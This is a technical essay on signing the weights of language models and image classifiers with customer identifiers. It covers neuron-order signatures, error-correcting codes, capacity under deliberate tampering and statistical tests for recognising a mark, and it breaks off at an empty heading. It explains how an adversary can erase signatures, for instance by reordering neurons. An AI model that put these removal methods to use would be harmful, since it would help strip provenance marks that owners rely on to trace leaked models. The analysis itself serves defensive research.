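Anybody can overwrite digits that barely affect the model, and customers often do so by accident. Converting the weights to 4 bits deletes these digits, and converting them back to 16 bits does not restore them. Fine-tuning can change them too, since shifting a weight by half a percent is enough to alter the last bit of its mantissa.

Some people remove the digits for reasons unrelated to signatures. In *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, Mei and Stamp (2025) removed them from nine image classifiers to save electricity, and accepted a loss of up to 1% in accuracy. They cite earlier experiments, mostly on small models, in which researchers overwrote between 19 and 27 of the 32 bits in every weight without degrading performance. A customer can erase as many bits without harming the model as an owner can write.

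A message spread over many weights can survive such changes, but it must be much shorter. By Costa's capacity formula, if the signature changes a typical weight as much as the later disturbance does, each weight can carry half a bit, for a total of 4 billion bits. If the signature's change is a hundredth of that size, the total is about 580,000 bits. These upper limits assume random noise and ideal codes, and apply to messages spread across weighted sums, like LineageMark's. A message written directly into the last few digits of each weight would be lost in both cases.

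### How many bits the order of neurons can hold

Each layer of a language model includes a feed-forward network with thousands of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, passes it through a fixed function and multiplies the result by its outgoing weights. The network then adds up the contributions of all its neurons. If the owner reorders the neurons and keeps each one's incoming and outgoing weights with it, the total stays the same, because the order of addition does not matter.

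Suppose neuron A produces 3 and has an outgoing weight of 2, while neuron B produces 5 and has an outgoing weight of 1. Their weighted total is 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11. After a complete swap, it is 5 × 1 + 3 × 2, which is still 11. If the owner swapped only the incoming weights, the total would be 5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 13, and the network would compute something else.

The first position can hold any of d neurons, the second any of the remaining d − 1, and so on, so there are d! possible orders. Choosing one of them can convey log₂(d!) bits. Three neurons have six orders, worth 2.6 bits. For large d, Stirling's formula gives

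log₂(d!) ≈ d·(log₂ d − 1.443) + ½·log₂(2πd)

With 8,192 neurons, log₂ d is 13, and the result is about 94,700 bits, or 11.6 bits per neuron. Llama 3.2-1B has 16 such networks, which together could hold 1.5 million bits. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 networks of 14,336 neurons each, and its limit is about 5.7 million bits if we include the other parts that can be reordered. That is only one bit for every 1,400 weights, but these bits can be stored without changing the value of any weight.

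In *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) stored signatures by reordering a model's weights without changing its output. For each place where they could do this, they picked 256 orders at random, so the choice among them stored one byte. With two such places in each of 32 layers, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model carried 64 bytes, or 512 bits. To read a byte, they applied all 256 orders to the original weights and chose the one whose result was closest to the suspect copy's weights.

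Fernandez and colleagues used so few orders because reading the message takes more computation as the number of candidate orders grows. Comparing complete matrices took about 20 minutes. A faster version compared only 100 rows. After strong noise was added to the weights, the full comparison read 99.6% of the bytes correctly and the faster one 51.4%. At 99.6% per byte, a 64-byte message would be read without error only about 77% of the time if the errors were independent. The researchers also warned that a customer who knows the method can erase the message by reordering the neurons again, without making the model worse.

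### From a customer number to an order

In *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes*, Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025) added a Reed–Solomon code, which can restore a message when some of its symbols are wrong or missing. They use "slot" to mean a place where the owner can choose an order. Llama 3.2-1B has 33 slots. Each of its 16 layers has one for the neurons and one for the attention heads, which are parallel units that combine information from different tokens. The remaining slot is for the numbers that represent each token.

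The owner converts the customer's identifier into one or more symbols and encodes them as a Reed–Solomon codeword with one symbol per slot. Each symbol selects an order for its slot. All the permitted orders are derangements, in which nothing stays in its original position. Luan and colleagues chose derangements because customers might otherwise compare their copies, find neurons in the same place in every copy, and so work out part of the original arrangement.

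The owner numbers all the derangements of a slot and spaces the ones that stand for symbols evenly through the list. With 1,000 derangements and ten symbols, only every hundredth derangement would stand for a symbol. If somebody reorders the slot at random, the new order probably won't stand for any symbol. The reader can then treat the symbol as missing, which is less harmful than an undetected error.

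To find the order in a suspect copy, the owner compares its columns of weights with those of the original model. A standard algorithm finds the pairing of columns with the smallest total distance. For example, if the original columns are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 3), and the copy's columns are (2.9, 3.1), (1.1, 0) and (0, 1.9), the best pairing matches the copy's columns to the third, first and second originals. The order is therefore 3, 1, 2, even though every column has changed slightly.

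Luan and colleagues prove that the matching is correct if every two original columns are more than twice as far apart as the largest change to any column. For columns of independent random numbers, this holds while the typical change to a weight is below about 70% of a weight's typical size. Random noise several times above this limit would still rarely cause a mismatch, because each column has thousands of entries and the noise in them mostly cancels out.

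Matching also avoids searching through candidate orders. Reading all 65 slots of Llama 2-7B took 34 seconds, compared with 423 seconds for Fernandez and colleagues' method of reading permutations on the same computer. Writing took four seconds.

Other transformations also leave a model's function unchanged. For example, a customer can multiply some weights by a constant and divide others by it. The reader cancels this rescaling by first scaling every row of the matrices to the same length. For attention heads, the reader uses only the weights that such transformations of the other attention matrices don't affect. Luan and colleagues applied these transformations in ten trials on every slot of each model and read every order correctly.

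### The smallest slot fixes the code

Every slot has to hold a symbol of the same size, so the slot with the fewest permitted orders limits that size. In both of the smaller Llama models, the slot with the fewest is an attention slot. Llama 3.2-1B has 32 heads in each layer, arranged in eight groups of four, and the heads in each group share some weights. The owner can reorder the groups and the heads within each group, but cannot move a head from one group to another.

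Eight groups have 40,320 orders, of which 14,833 are derangements. Four heads have 24 orders, of which nine are derangements. An attention slot in Llama 3.2-1B therefore has

14,833 × 9^8 ≈ 6.4 × 10^11

permitted orders. Llama 3.2-3B has groups of three heads, and only two of the six orders of three heads are derangements. Its attention slots have just 14,833 × 2^8 = 3,797,248 permitted orders.

Luan and colleagues wanted at least 10 million identifiers and a probability of at most 0.0001 that a reordered slot would go undetected. If q of the permitted orders each stand for a different symbol, a random permitted order stands for a symbol with probability q divided by the number of permitted orders, so q can be at most 0.0001 times that number. They also required q to be a power of two, so that a symbol is a whole number of bits.

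| | Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Slots | 33 | 57 |
| Permitted orders in the smallest slot | 6.4 × 10^11 | 3,797,248 |
| Multiplied by 0.0001 | 63.9 million | 380 |
| Largest possible symbol | 25 bits | 8 bits |
| Message | one 24-bit symbol | three 8-bit symbols |
| Missing symbols the code can restore | 32 | 54 |

Ten million identifiers require 23.3 bits, which rounds up to 24. The 1B model needs only one symbol, because its slots can hold symbols of up to 25 bits. The 3B model needs three symbols of eight bits each, because its slots are too small for 12-bit symbols. Counting every order instead of only derangements would have made room for 12-bit symbols, so two would have been enough.

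The 0.0001 limit is conservative because it is based on the assumption that tampering always produces a derangement. Luan and colleagues simulated 100 million alterations for each of several head arrangements and ways of reordering, and the undetected share was always below the limit.

With a single message symbol, a Reed–Solomon code is a form of repetition. The polynomial behind the codeword is a constant, so every slot holds the same number multiplied by a different secret factor. If the other 32 slots are visibly damaged, the remaining one is enough to identify the customer.

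Both models carry 24 message bits, although the 1B model's slots could hold about 1.5 million if nobody disturbed them. Most of this difference comes from giving every slot the same small symbol and using nearly all the slots for redundancy. A longer message would be possible with less protection. In Llama 3.1-8B, which has 65 slots with 24-bit symbols, 33 message symbols would carry 792 bits and leave enough redundancy to restore 32 missing symbols or correct 16 undetected errors. Luan and colleagues did not test messages of this length.

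### How well the order survives

Luan and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They quantised the weights to 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits, pruned 50% or 70% of them with two methods, and fine-tuned the models on 1 million to 100 million tokens. Across these 78 tests, one of 4,550 symbols was wrong. The code corrected it, so every identifier was readable.

The paper's results table places the error in Llama 3.2-1B, but the accompanying discussion places it in Llama 3.1-8B. Both attribute it to fine-tuning on 100 million tokens. One wrong symbol is well within what the code can correct in either model.

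By that stage, fine-tuning had ruined both models. Llama 3.2-1B's perplexity had risen from 8.49 to 1,667, and its score on HellaSwag, a four-choice test, had fallen from 53.6% to 25.7%, about the same as guessing. The neuron order thus lasted longer than the model's usefulness. However, the fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation, merged into the weights afterwards. Luan and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, which can change the weights in more directions.

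Reordering changes the outputs slightly because computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order of addition. Perplexity rose by at most 0.001. The most likely next token changed in 0.13% of cases for Llama 2-7B, 1.1% to 1.5% for four of the other models, and 7.7% for Gemma-7B, even though Gemma's perplexity was almost unchanged. The simpler reordering method, which has no error-correcting code, had the same effect on Gemma, so the code did not cause these changes.

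A reordered model behaves almost exactly like the original, so nobody can read the message from its answers. A verifier needs the weights of both the suspect copy and the original model, so an outsider who has only the signed copy cannot verify the signature.

Deliberate reordering is the main weakness. In 2 million trials on each of the two smallest models, Luan and colleagues reordered as many random slots as the code could tolerate and recovered the identifier every time. An appendix lists this number as 56 of the 57 slots for the 3B model. That is probably a mistake, because the code can restore only 54 slots and a single intact slot could not determine a three-symbol message.

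Reordering every slot made the identifier unreadable in all 2 million trials on each model. A customer can therefore erase the message this way, but is very unlikely to frame somebody else, because none of the trials produced another valid identifier. The owner can still put the neurons back in their original order by matching the columns to the original model. This does not recover the erased identifier, but it would restore the positions that a signature such as LineageMark's depends on.

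## How much of the message survives deliberate tampering

Reordering neurons can erase a signature without making the model worse. Most other tampering that damages the signature also damages the model. An owner can therefore ask how many bits survive the most damaging change an adversary would accept. In an experiment with six schemes on an image classifier, a 1,024-bit identity message needed between 1,300 and more than 8,000 embedded bits, depending on the scheme and how much accuracy the adversary would give up.

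### Capacity under the worst change

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks*, treat a signature as a communication channel. The owner sends a message m of L bits by signing the model. An adversary then changes the weights by some amount θ, and the reader recovers a message m̂ that may contain errors. The adversary can choose any θ that lowers the model's score E by no more than δ. The capacity is

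C(δ, L) = min over θ of [ max over p(m) of I(m; m̂) ]

subject to E(signed model + θ) ≥ E(signed model) − δ

I(m; m̂) is the mutual information, the average number of bits the reading reveals about the message. For example, if each of 1,000 bits independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the reading reveals about 531 bits. The owner chooses how often to use each message, p(m), to maximize this number, and the adversary chooses θ to minimize it.

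Li and colleagues prove that capacity lies between zero and L and never rises as δ grows, since an adversary who accepts a larger loss can still make every change that causes a smaller one. They also prove that a longer signature has at least as much capacity as a shorter one, provided that the owner writes and reads each bit independently. This corresponds to giving each bit a fixed amount of resources. If the bits instead share a fixed total of resources, the information levels off as the signature gets longer, and a long identity message may not fit however long the signature is.

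Nobody can try every possible change to a network's weights, so Li and colleagues work with a bound:

C(δ, L) ≤ L × (1 − H(ε))

Here ε is the highest bit error rate the adversary can cause within the permitted loss, up to 50%, and H is the binary entropy function. The right-hand side is Shannon's limit for random errors.

To estimate ε, a tester tampers with the signed model step by step and records the BER and the model's score after each step. This method can only overestimate capacity, because a different way of tampering might cause more errors for the same drop in score. Suppose the tester's method flips 10% of the bits but a better one would flip 20%. For a 2,000-bit signature, the tester would calculate a capacity of about 1,060 bits, when the better method would lower the bound to about 560. The tester would also recommend signatures about half as long as necessary.

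Tests of whether a watermark resists removal have often missed stronger attacks. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) lists several schemes whose developers reported resistance to removal before other researchers removed the marks.

The overestimate can also be very large. Reordering neurons doesn't reduce the network's accuracy, so the definition allows it even at δ = 0. The Uchida scheme averages a layer's filters, so reordering the filters within that layer doesn't affect the message. Reordering the layer before it, however, would rearrange the averages, and reading the bits would be no better than guessing. Unless the reader first restores the original order, the scheme's true capacity under this definition is close to zero at any message length.

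### The shortest sufficient length

Signing also lowers the model's score. Li and colleagues call this drop F(L) and expect it to grow with the length of the signature. They assume the owner wants to identify every copy whose score is within Δ of the unsigned model's, and that copies with lower scores are not worth protecting.

Let δ*(L) be the smallest loss at which an adversary can reduce the capacity to J bits, the length of the identity message. The signature is long enough when

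F(L) + δ*(L) ≥ Δ

The shortest sufficient length is the smallest L that meets this condition. An adversary could make a shorter signature unreadable while keeping the model within the protected range, and a longer one harms the model more than necessary. If F(L) alone reaches Δ, signing itself pushes the model out of that range.

For example, the published estimate for the Uchida scheme with a protected range of one percentage point is 1,600 bits. Signing a message of this length lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, so the adversary has to lower it by the other 0.7 points to reduce the surviving information to 1,024 bits.

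Both losses count towards Δ, so a scheme can meet the condition at a shorter length by harming the model more. An owner comparing schemes therefore has to look at F(L) as well as the length.

### Six schemes with a 1,024-bit identity

Li and colleagues tested six schemes on ResNet-50, an image classifier they trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They chose a 1,024-bit identity message to match a standard digital signature.

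Two of the schemes store bits in the weights. The Uchida scheme uses the signs of weighted sums, and dither modulation uses narrow strips on the number line. MTLSign reads each bit from the network's internal responses to a secret input. The other three schemes use only the network's labels for secret trigger images. With ten classes, each label can carry three whole bits, so 1,024 bits require 342 triggers. For their triggers, one of these schemes adds content to images, exponential weighting uses ordinary training images, and frontier stitching uses images that the network can only just classify.

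The simulated adversary had the owner's key and 10% of the training data. It tried to replace the message with a random one while keeping the classifier accurate. A random message matches the original in about half its bits, so complete success would mean a bit error rate of 50%. Li and colleagues also tried fine-tuning and pruning, but overwriting the message gave the lowest estimates of capacity. They ran every test five times.

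The next table gives the shortest sufficient lengths for three protected ranges. The error rates come from solving 1,024 = L × (1 − H(ε)) for ε and are not in the paper.

| Scheme | Bits, 1-point range | Bits, 2-point range | Bits, 3-point range | Implied BER, 1 point | Implied BER, 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | 1,600 | 2,100 | 3,600 | 7% | 20% |
| Dither modulation | 3,900 | at least 8,192 | at least 8,192 | 21% | 30% or more |
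| MTLSign | 1,300 | 1,600 | 1,900 | 3% | 10% |
| Added content | 1,500 | 1,900 | 4,100 | 6% | 21% |
| Exponential weighting | 1,800 | 2,800 | 5,000 | 9% | 24% |
| Frontier stitching | 1,450 | 1,850 | 2,800 | 5% | 16% |

For the Uchida scheme at 1,600 bits, the ratio of message bits to embedded bits is 0.64, so H(ε) must be 0.36, which gives an error rate of about 7%. At 3,600 bits, the ratio is 0.28 and the error rate is about 20%. These rates apply after tampering has lowered accuracy by 0.7 points at 1,600 bits and 2.6 points at 3,600 bits, because signing accounts for the rest of the protected range.

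Some of the lengths are uncertain. Li and colleagues give 3,600 bits, plus or minus 600, which corresponds to error rates of 17% to 22%.

The Uchida scheme's implied bit error rate nearly triples between the one-point and three-point ranges, and the signature must more than double in length. All these lengths assume an ideal code. Under the standard approximation for codes of limited length, keeping the message error rate to 1% would take about 1,740 embedded bits at the lower bit error rate and 4,000 at the higher one.

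Dither modulation performs worst under deliberate tampering, although it carried the most bits in undisturbed networks. In tests by Li, Tondi and Barni, signatures of up to 4,096 bits survived 20 more passes through the training data without an error. They tested only fine-tuning and pruning, which users often do without meaning to remove a signature, and left deliberate removal to future work.

The capacity is low because the strips are narrow. An adversary with the key can overwrite a bit with as small a change as the owner needed to write it, so the network loses little accuracy. With the sign rule, the adversary instead has to push each sum all the way past zero.

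### Repeated readings with small random changes

An adversary who wants to keep the model accurate will stop tampering as soon as the message becomes unreadable. Li and colleagues reasoned that slightly different versions of the damaged model might therefore still give the right message. In their method, the reader makes many small random changes to the damaged model, reads the message after each one and takes a majority vote on every bit.

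Bansal and colleagues introduced a method that adds random noise to several copies of a model's weights and uses the median result to decide whether a mark is present. If the noise on each weight has standard deviation σ and an adversary moves the weights by a total distance of less than ρ, the median is guaranteed not to fall below the 100 × Φ(−ρ/σ) percentile of the noisy results before tampering, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For ρ = σ, that is the 16th percentile.

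The guarantee covers any change that moves the weights by no more than ρ, whatever its effect on accuracy. Reordering neurons can move the weights much further than ρ without reducing accuracy. The distance ρ is also small compared with the noise, which has a total length of about 3,300σ in a network with 11 million weights, about the size of the ResNet-18 that Bansal and colleagues used.

A black-box reader cannot add noise to hidden weights, so Li and colleagues change the key instead. For each of 10,000 random changes to the weights, they look for a change to the key that has the same effect on the embedding loss. They then train a small neural network to produce more such key changes, and the reader uses 100 of them. In a second version, the owner also trains the signed model further so that its message stays readable when the key changes slightly.

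The next table gives the results for a protected range of one point. Harm is the accuracy lost through signing, in percentage points.

| Scheme | Bits, one reading | Harm | Bits, 100 readings | Harm | Bits, 100 readings and extra training | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | 1,600 | 0.296 | 1,350 | 0.168 | 1,250 | 0.233 |
| Dither modulation | 3,900 | 0.376 | 2,500 | 0.241 | 2,400 | 0.417 |
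| MTLSign | 1,300 | 0.162 | 1,250 | 0.156 | 1,250 | 0.233 |
| Added content | 1,500 | 0.130 | 1,400 | 0.121 | 1,300 | 0.236 |
| Exponential weighting | 1,800 | 0.156 | 1,650 | 0.143 | 1,450 | 0.251 |
| Frontier stitching | 1,450 | 0.124 | 1,350 | 0.115 | 1,250 | 0.235 |

Repeated reading doesn't change the model, so it reduces harm only by allowing a shorter signature. For four of the six schemes, this reduces the harm by between 0.006 and 0.013 points, or about one image in a test set of 10,000. The extra training shortens most signatures further but roughly doubles the harm for the schemes that read labels.

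The Uchida scheme's reduction in harm looks larger than it is. The paper lists a harm of 0.296 points for 1,600 bits read once but 0.199 points for 1,600 bits read repeatedly, although the signed model should be the same in both cases.

Repeated reading helps more when the protected range is wider. With a range of three points, it reduces the length the Uchida scheme needs from 3,600 bits to about 2,000, or 1,800 with the extra training. (The paper swaps the last two lengths, but the harm figures beside them fit the order given here.) Repeated reading alone lowers the implied BER from 20% to about 11%. Dither modulation needs 7,400 bits, or 6,000 with the extra training, which lowers accuracy by 1.04 points.

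Li and colleagues say the method breaks the capacity bottleneck. They calculate that L/C readings could be enough to identify as many as 2^L owners. With L = 1,600 and C = 1,024, that would mean recovering all 1,600 bits from two readings. This would be possible only if each reading were a new transmission with new errors. But every reading comes from the same damaged weights, and adding random noise to them cannot create information about the message, so repeated readings can only help the reader use the remaining information better.

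In the Uchida scheme, adding noise to the sums and taking a vote probably wouldn't recover a bit that an adversary has flipped. Suppose a bit should be 1 but the adversary has pushed its sum to −0.1. If the noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, more than half of the noisy sums will still be below zero, so the vote will usually be wrong too. At best, the noise makes the bit nearly random, but it does the same to a correct bit whose sum is just above zero. The same argument applies to dither modulation, because the noise is equally likely to push a sum either way from the edge of a strip.

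The measured improvement for these two schemes therefore probably comes from the network that generates the key changes. Its training data depend on the signed model and the correct message, so it may have learned part of the message. Reading an unsigned model with the same generated keys would test this. If more than half of the bits matched the message, the reader would be supplying some of the information.

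### How reliable the estimates are

The bound L × (1 − H(ε)) uses one average error rate for the whole signature. If some bits are more reliable than others, the signature can hold more information than the bound gives. Suppose half the bits are always right and the rest are random guesses. The average error rate is 25%, so the formula gives 0.19 bits of information per embedded bit, but an owner who knows which half is reliable can store 0.5 bits per embedded bit. Errors that always occur together also leave more information than independent ones.

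The bound still holds if the adversary can choose where the errors fall, because scattering them at random leaves exactly the amount of information that the formula gives. An adversary with the key can probably do this by choosing which bits to overwrite. If the adversary lacks the key, the errors depend on how the damage affects each bit, and the same average bit error rate may leave more of the message readable.

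An adversary who also knows the error-correcting code could choose errors that do more harm than random ones. At a BER of 7%, correcting every pattern of errors takes about 2,400 embedded bits for a 1,024-bit message under the best general guarantee, compared with 1,600 for random errors. At 20%, it takes more than 30,000 instead of 3,600. Above 25%, as with dither modulation, no code can guarantee correction of a long message. Secretly scrambling the codeword would prevent the adversary from choosing the harmful patterns, but only if the scrambling secret did not leak with the key.

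The averages also don't show differences between copies. If the same tampering left 10% of the bits wrong in half of the copies and 30% in the other half, the average would be 20%. A code that can correct errors in at most 20% of the bits would then fail on the half with 30%.

In other respects, the experiment is pessimistic. An adversary would normally not have the key, and an appendix to the paper suggests how much this matters. It considers secret triggers that look like ordinary images, so that an adversary who lowers accuracy by δ lowers it by the same amount on the triggers. With B classes, the BER is then

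ε = (δ/2) × B/(B − 1)

For ten classes and a loss of three points, this is 1.7%, and a 1,024-bit message would need about 1,170 embedded bits. Exponential weighting, which uses triggers of this kind, needed 5,000 when the adversary had the key. The simplified calculation may explain part of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the key, because an adversary who has the key can attack the triggers without lowering accuracy on other images.

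When Li and colleagues gave the adversary 20% or 30% of the training data instead of 10%, estimated capacity fell for all six schemes. An adversary with more data can more easily repair the classifier while damaging the message. An owner therefore has to decide how strong an adversary to plan for before choosing a message length.

The smallest differences in the results are also hard to measure. Many of the published losses from signing are below 0.3 percentage points, which is about how much a CIFAR-10 test score varies by chance. Several schemes' losses also grow almost exactly in proportion to length, which suggests they come from a fitted line. The large gap between dither modulation and the other schemes is much more convincing than the ranking of schemes whose lengths differ by 100 bits.

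### What language models would require

To apply this method to language models, researchers would need two curves for each scheme. The first would show how much performance the model loses through signing as the message gets longer, and the second would show the highest BER an adversary can cause for each further loss of performance. Ding and colleagues measured a version of both. Their signature in a language model's activations left perplexity almost unchanged up to 16 bits, but perplexity rose above 150 at 32 and 64 bits. For comparison, LLaMA-2-7B, one of their signed models, had a perplexity of 5.91 with a shorter signature.

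They also made five kinds of changes to five signed models and recorded the share of correct bits and the perplexity after each change. The messages apparently had eight bits, because every share is a multiple of one eighth. If so, 14 of the 200 bits were wrong, and 15 of the 25 messages were fully correct. These figures don't give a worst-case curve, because they didn't search for the changes that would corrupt the most bits. In LLaMA-3-8B, distillation left three of the eight bits wrong while perplexity improved slightly, from 6.20 to 6.12, so a limit on lost performance would not have ruled out this change.

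The choice of test matters at least as much for language models as for image classifiers. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, studied a mark stored in a model's weights but read from the text the model generates. It shows only whether the text came from that model. In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, they detected the mark in 85.6% to 94.8% of texts after rounding the weights to 8 bits or pruning 30% of them. After a short low-rank fine-tuning, they detected it in only 28.8% of texts from Llama-2-7B and 11.6% from Mistral-7B.

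Shekhar and colleagues also derived a worst-case limit on the rate of missed detections, based on how far a change to the model can shift the scores of possible next tokens. In all eight cases they tested, the limit was 100%, so it guaranteed nothing. A worst-case formula may therefore be too cautious to help an owner choose a signature without other evidence.

Tests of deliberate tampering are essential for this estimate. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, found that tests with ordinary changes had overstated the robustness of ten ownership schemes for language models. Zhang and colleagues, who developed LineageMark, assume an adversary who knows the method but not the key. Comparing LineageMark with the image classifiers would require results for adversaries with and without the key, because access to the key may account for most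 of the lost capacity.

Researchers would also have to agree on how to measure performance. For the image classifiers, one accuracy figure was enough. Nasery and colleagues average a language model's accuracy on four benchmarks, relative to the original model. *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (2024) instead describes an adversary who removes information about the owner while keeping nearly all the information the model uses for its task. This approach doesn't require choosing a benchmark, but the information would be difficult to measure in a large language model.

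Measuring a small loss of accuracy requires many test questions. With 14,000 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so a protected range of one point would be hard to test. Asking the signed and unsigned models the same questions would reduce this error. To measure a BER of 7% to within one percentage point, researchers would need about 2,500 independent bits, or about 80 copies with different 32-bit signatures. They would also have to report which bits failed in each copy, because the average BER is not enough to calculate how many whole messages a code would recover.

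## Recognising a known signature and reading an unknown message

An owner who knows which signature to look for can recognise it even when many of its bits are wrong. If the owner accepts a one-in-a-million chance of claiming an unrelated model, up to 20% of the bits can be wrong in a 64-bit signature, and up to 42% in a 1,024-bit signature. But to read an unknown customer number, the owner needs every bit of the final message to be right.

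### Counting matches

Suppose the owner reads L bits from a suspect model and compares them with a registered signature. If the model has nothing to do with the signature, each bit matches with probability one half, like a coin toss. The chance that at least m bits match is

[ (L choose m) + (L choose m+1) + … + (L choose L) ] / 2^L

This is a binomial test. The owner sets a false-match limit, the highest acceptable chance of claiming an unrelated model, and then finds the smallest m that meets it.

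| Length | Matches needed, limit 1 in 1,000 | Highest BER | Matches needed, limit 1 in a million | Highest BER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 45 | 29.7% | 51 | 20.3% |
| 256 bits | 154 | 39.8% | 167 | 34.8% |
| 1,024 bits | 562 | 45.1% | 589 | 42.5% |

A longer signature can be recognised at a higher BER because the share of bits that match by chance stays closer to one half. The highest allowed BER for a signature of L bits is roughly 1/2 − z/(2√L), where z is 3.09 if the limit on chance matches is one in a thousand and 4.75 if it is one in a million. Even a perfect match needs at least 10 bits to meet the first limit and 20 bits to meet the second.

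### Why a longer signature can be stronger evidence

Under a fixed embedding budget, a longer signature has a higher BER but also more bits to count. The next table uses BER = Q(√(S/L)), where L is the signature length in bits and S is the total squared change divided by the noise variance of a single weight. S is 173, which gives a 64-bit signature a BER of 5%.

| Length | BER | Typical matches | Chance that an unrelated model matches as well |
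|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.05% | 16 | 1.5 × 10^−5 |
| 64 bits | 5% | 61 | 2 × 10^−15 |
| 256 bits | 21% | 203 | 4 × 10^−22 |
| 1,024 bits | 34% | 675 | 6 × 10^−25 |

The 16-bit signature is almost always read without error, but it provides by far the weakest evidence that a network was signed. With 1,024 bits, about a third are read incorrectly, but the 675 matches are more than ten standard deviations above the 512 expected by chance. For very long signatures, the probability of matching as well by chance levels off at about 4 × 10^−26.

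Length matters here only because the reader reduces each sum to a 0 or a 1. An owner who knows the signature can multiply each sum by its expected sign and add the results. The total is √S, or about 13, standard deviations from zero, whatever the signature's length. For recognition alone, the whole signature works like a single bit that uses the entire budget, which helps explain why zero-bit marks tend to withstand more damage than multi-bit ones.

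### HDMark's verification tests

Poursiami and colleagues used the binomial test for HDMark, their signature for hyperdimensional classifiers. With 64-bit signatures and a limit of one in a thousand, they recognised the signature in every trial for 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and learning rule, and in 98% of trials for the twelfth. With a limit of one in a million, the rates were 90–100%. The rates are high partly because they had chosen the weakest signature that passed the stricter test in at least 95% of validation trials.

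They then changed the length of the signature but kept the strength the same. A 16-bit signature could never meet the limit of one in a million, because all 16 bits would match by chance with a probability of 1.5 × 10^−5. Signatures of 64 and 128 bits met the limit in 94–98% of trials, although only 82–90% of the bits in the 128-bit signatures were correct.

Recognition also worked after damage that would have made a customer number unreadable. An adversary can reorder the entries of the classifier's vectors without changing its predictions, which makes the bits read from them no better than guesses. The owner can undo most of the reordering by comparing the outputs of the original and suspect encoders. For two of the three learning rules, this recovered only 74% and 84% of the bits on average, but the signature was still recognised in 79% and 95% of trials, respectively, at a false-positive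 rate of one in a thousand.

To measure false matches, Poursiami and colleagues tried 60,000 wrong keys on signed models. The formula predicts that 0.84% will reach 42 matches and 0.078% will reach 45. The measured rates were 0.80% and 0.07%. No wrong key reached 51 matches, but 60,000 trials are too few to test the limit of one in a million well, because at that rate they would produce only 0.06 such keys on average. Even if the true rate were ten times the limit, the chance of seeing none would be about 55%.

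The test guards against coincidence but not against someone who searches for a key that works. At the stricter limit, about one random key in a million will yield a matching signature from any given model, and a computer can try a million keys quickly. Poursiami and colleagues therefore require the owner to commit to a key and identity before release, for example by publishing a timestamped hash of them. Checking many models also makes false matches more likely. An owner who checks 100,000 unrelated models for one 64-bit signature, accepting 45 or more matching bits, should expect about 78 false matches.

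### Finding one customer among many

A company that wants to trace a leak has to compare the reading with every customer's signature, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If one comparison gives a false match with probability f, then N independent comparisons give at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ N·f

when N·f is small. To keep the overall limit at one in a million with 1,000 customers, each comparison needs a limit of one in a billion.

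| Candidates | 64 bits | 256 bits | 1,024 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 matches (BER up to 20.3%) | 167 (34.8%) | 589 (42.5%) |
| 1,000 | 56 (12.5%) | 176 (31.3%) | 609 (40.5%) |
| 10 million | 60 (6.3%) | 187 (27.0%) | 630 (38.5%) |

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) applied this rule to an image generator in *The Stable Signature*. They fine-tuned part of the model so that every image it produced carried the customer's 48-bit signature. For a limit of one in a million, the number of matching bits needed rose from 41 with one candidate to 44 with 1,000. With 100,000 candidates, they named the right customer for 98% of unaltered images, but only 40% of images that were cropped, brightened and compressed.

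A false positive flags an image that the company's models did not produce, while a false accusation correctly flags an image but names the wrong customer. The tests produced no false accusations, because a threshold strict enough to prevent false positives also rules out nearly all wrong customers. The drawback is that more leaks go untraced as the number of customers grows. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the same pattern for watermarks in text.

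### An example with ten million customers

A company with ten million customers needs 24-bit numbers to give each customer a different one, because 2^24 is about 16.8 million. With the same budget as before (S = 173), the BER is only 0.4%, and the company reads the whole number correctly from 92% of leaked copies.

The other 8% are a serious problem because about 60% of all 24-bit numbers belong to a customer, so a wrong reading will usually point to the wrong customer. An unrelated model will also produce a customer's number about 60% of the time, so even a reading that exactly matches a customer's number doesn't show that the model came from this company.

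The company could instead give every customer a longer random signature and look for the closest match in its list. The next table shows the results for an overall false-match limit of one in a million, assuming independent errors.

| Length | BER | Wrong bits allowed | Leaked copies traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 5% | 4 | 78% |
| 256 bits | 21% | 69 | 99.6% |
| 1,024 bits | 34% | 394 | 99.9% |

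Lengthening the signature from 64 to 256 bits quadruples the bit error rate but cuts the share of untraced copies from 22% to less than 1%. The identity message is still 24 bits, so the remaining bits are redundancy, and the list of random signatures acts as an error-correcting code. Even without errors, the signature needs at least 44 bits, about 23 to identify one customer among ten million and 20 to keep the probability of a chance match with any of them below one in a million.

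The company cannot use the same tolerance to read an arbitrary 256-bit message. If all 2^256 strings are possible messages, a wrong bit produces another possible message, so the error cannot be detected. At a BER of 21%, the chance of reading all 256 bits correctly is about 10^−26. An error-correcting code can help only by making most strings invalid, which leaves fewer bits for the message. By Shannon's limit, a code could recover at most about 69 message bits from these 256.

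A signature can be matched to a list of known customers' signatures even when about half of its bytes are misread. Fernandez and colleagues stored 64 bytes in the order of LLaMA's weights, and after strong noise their faster reading method got about half of the bytes wrong. An unrelated reading matches a given byte with probability 1/256, so the chance that it matches at least 32 of one customer's 64 bytes is about 10^−59. With ten million customers, the chance that it matches any customer's signature this well is about 10^−52.

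### Decoding as false proof

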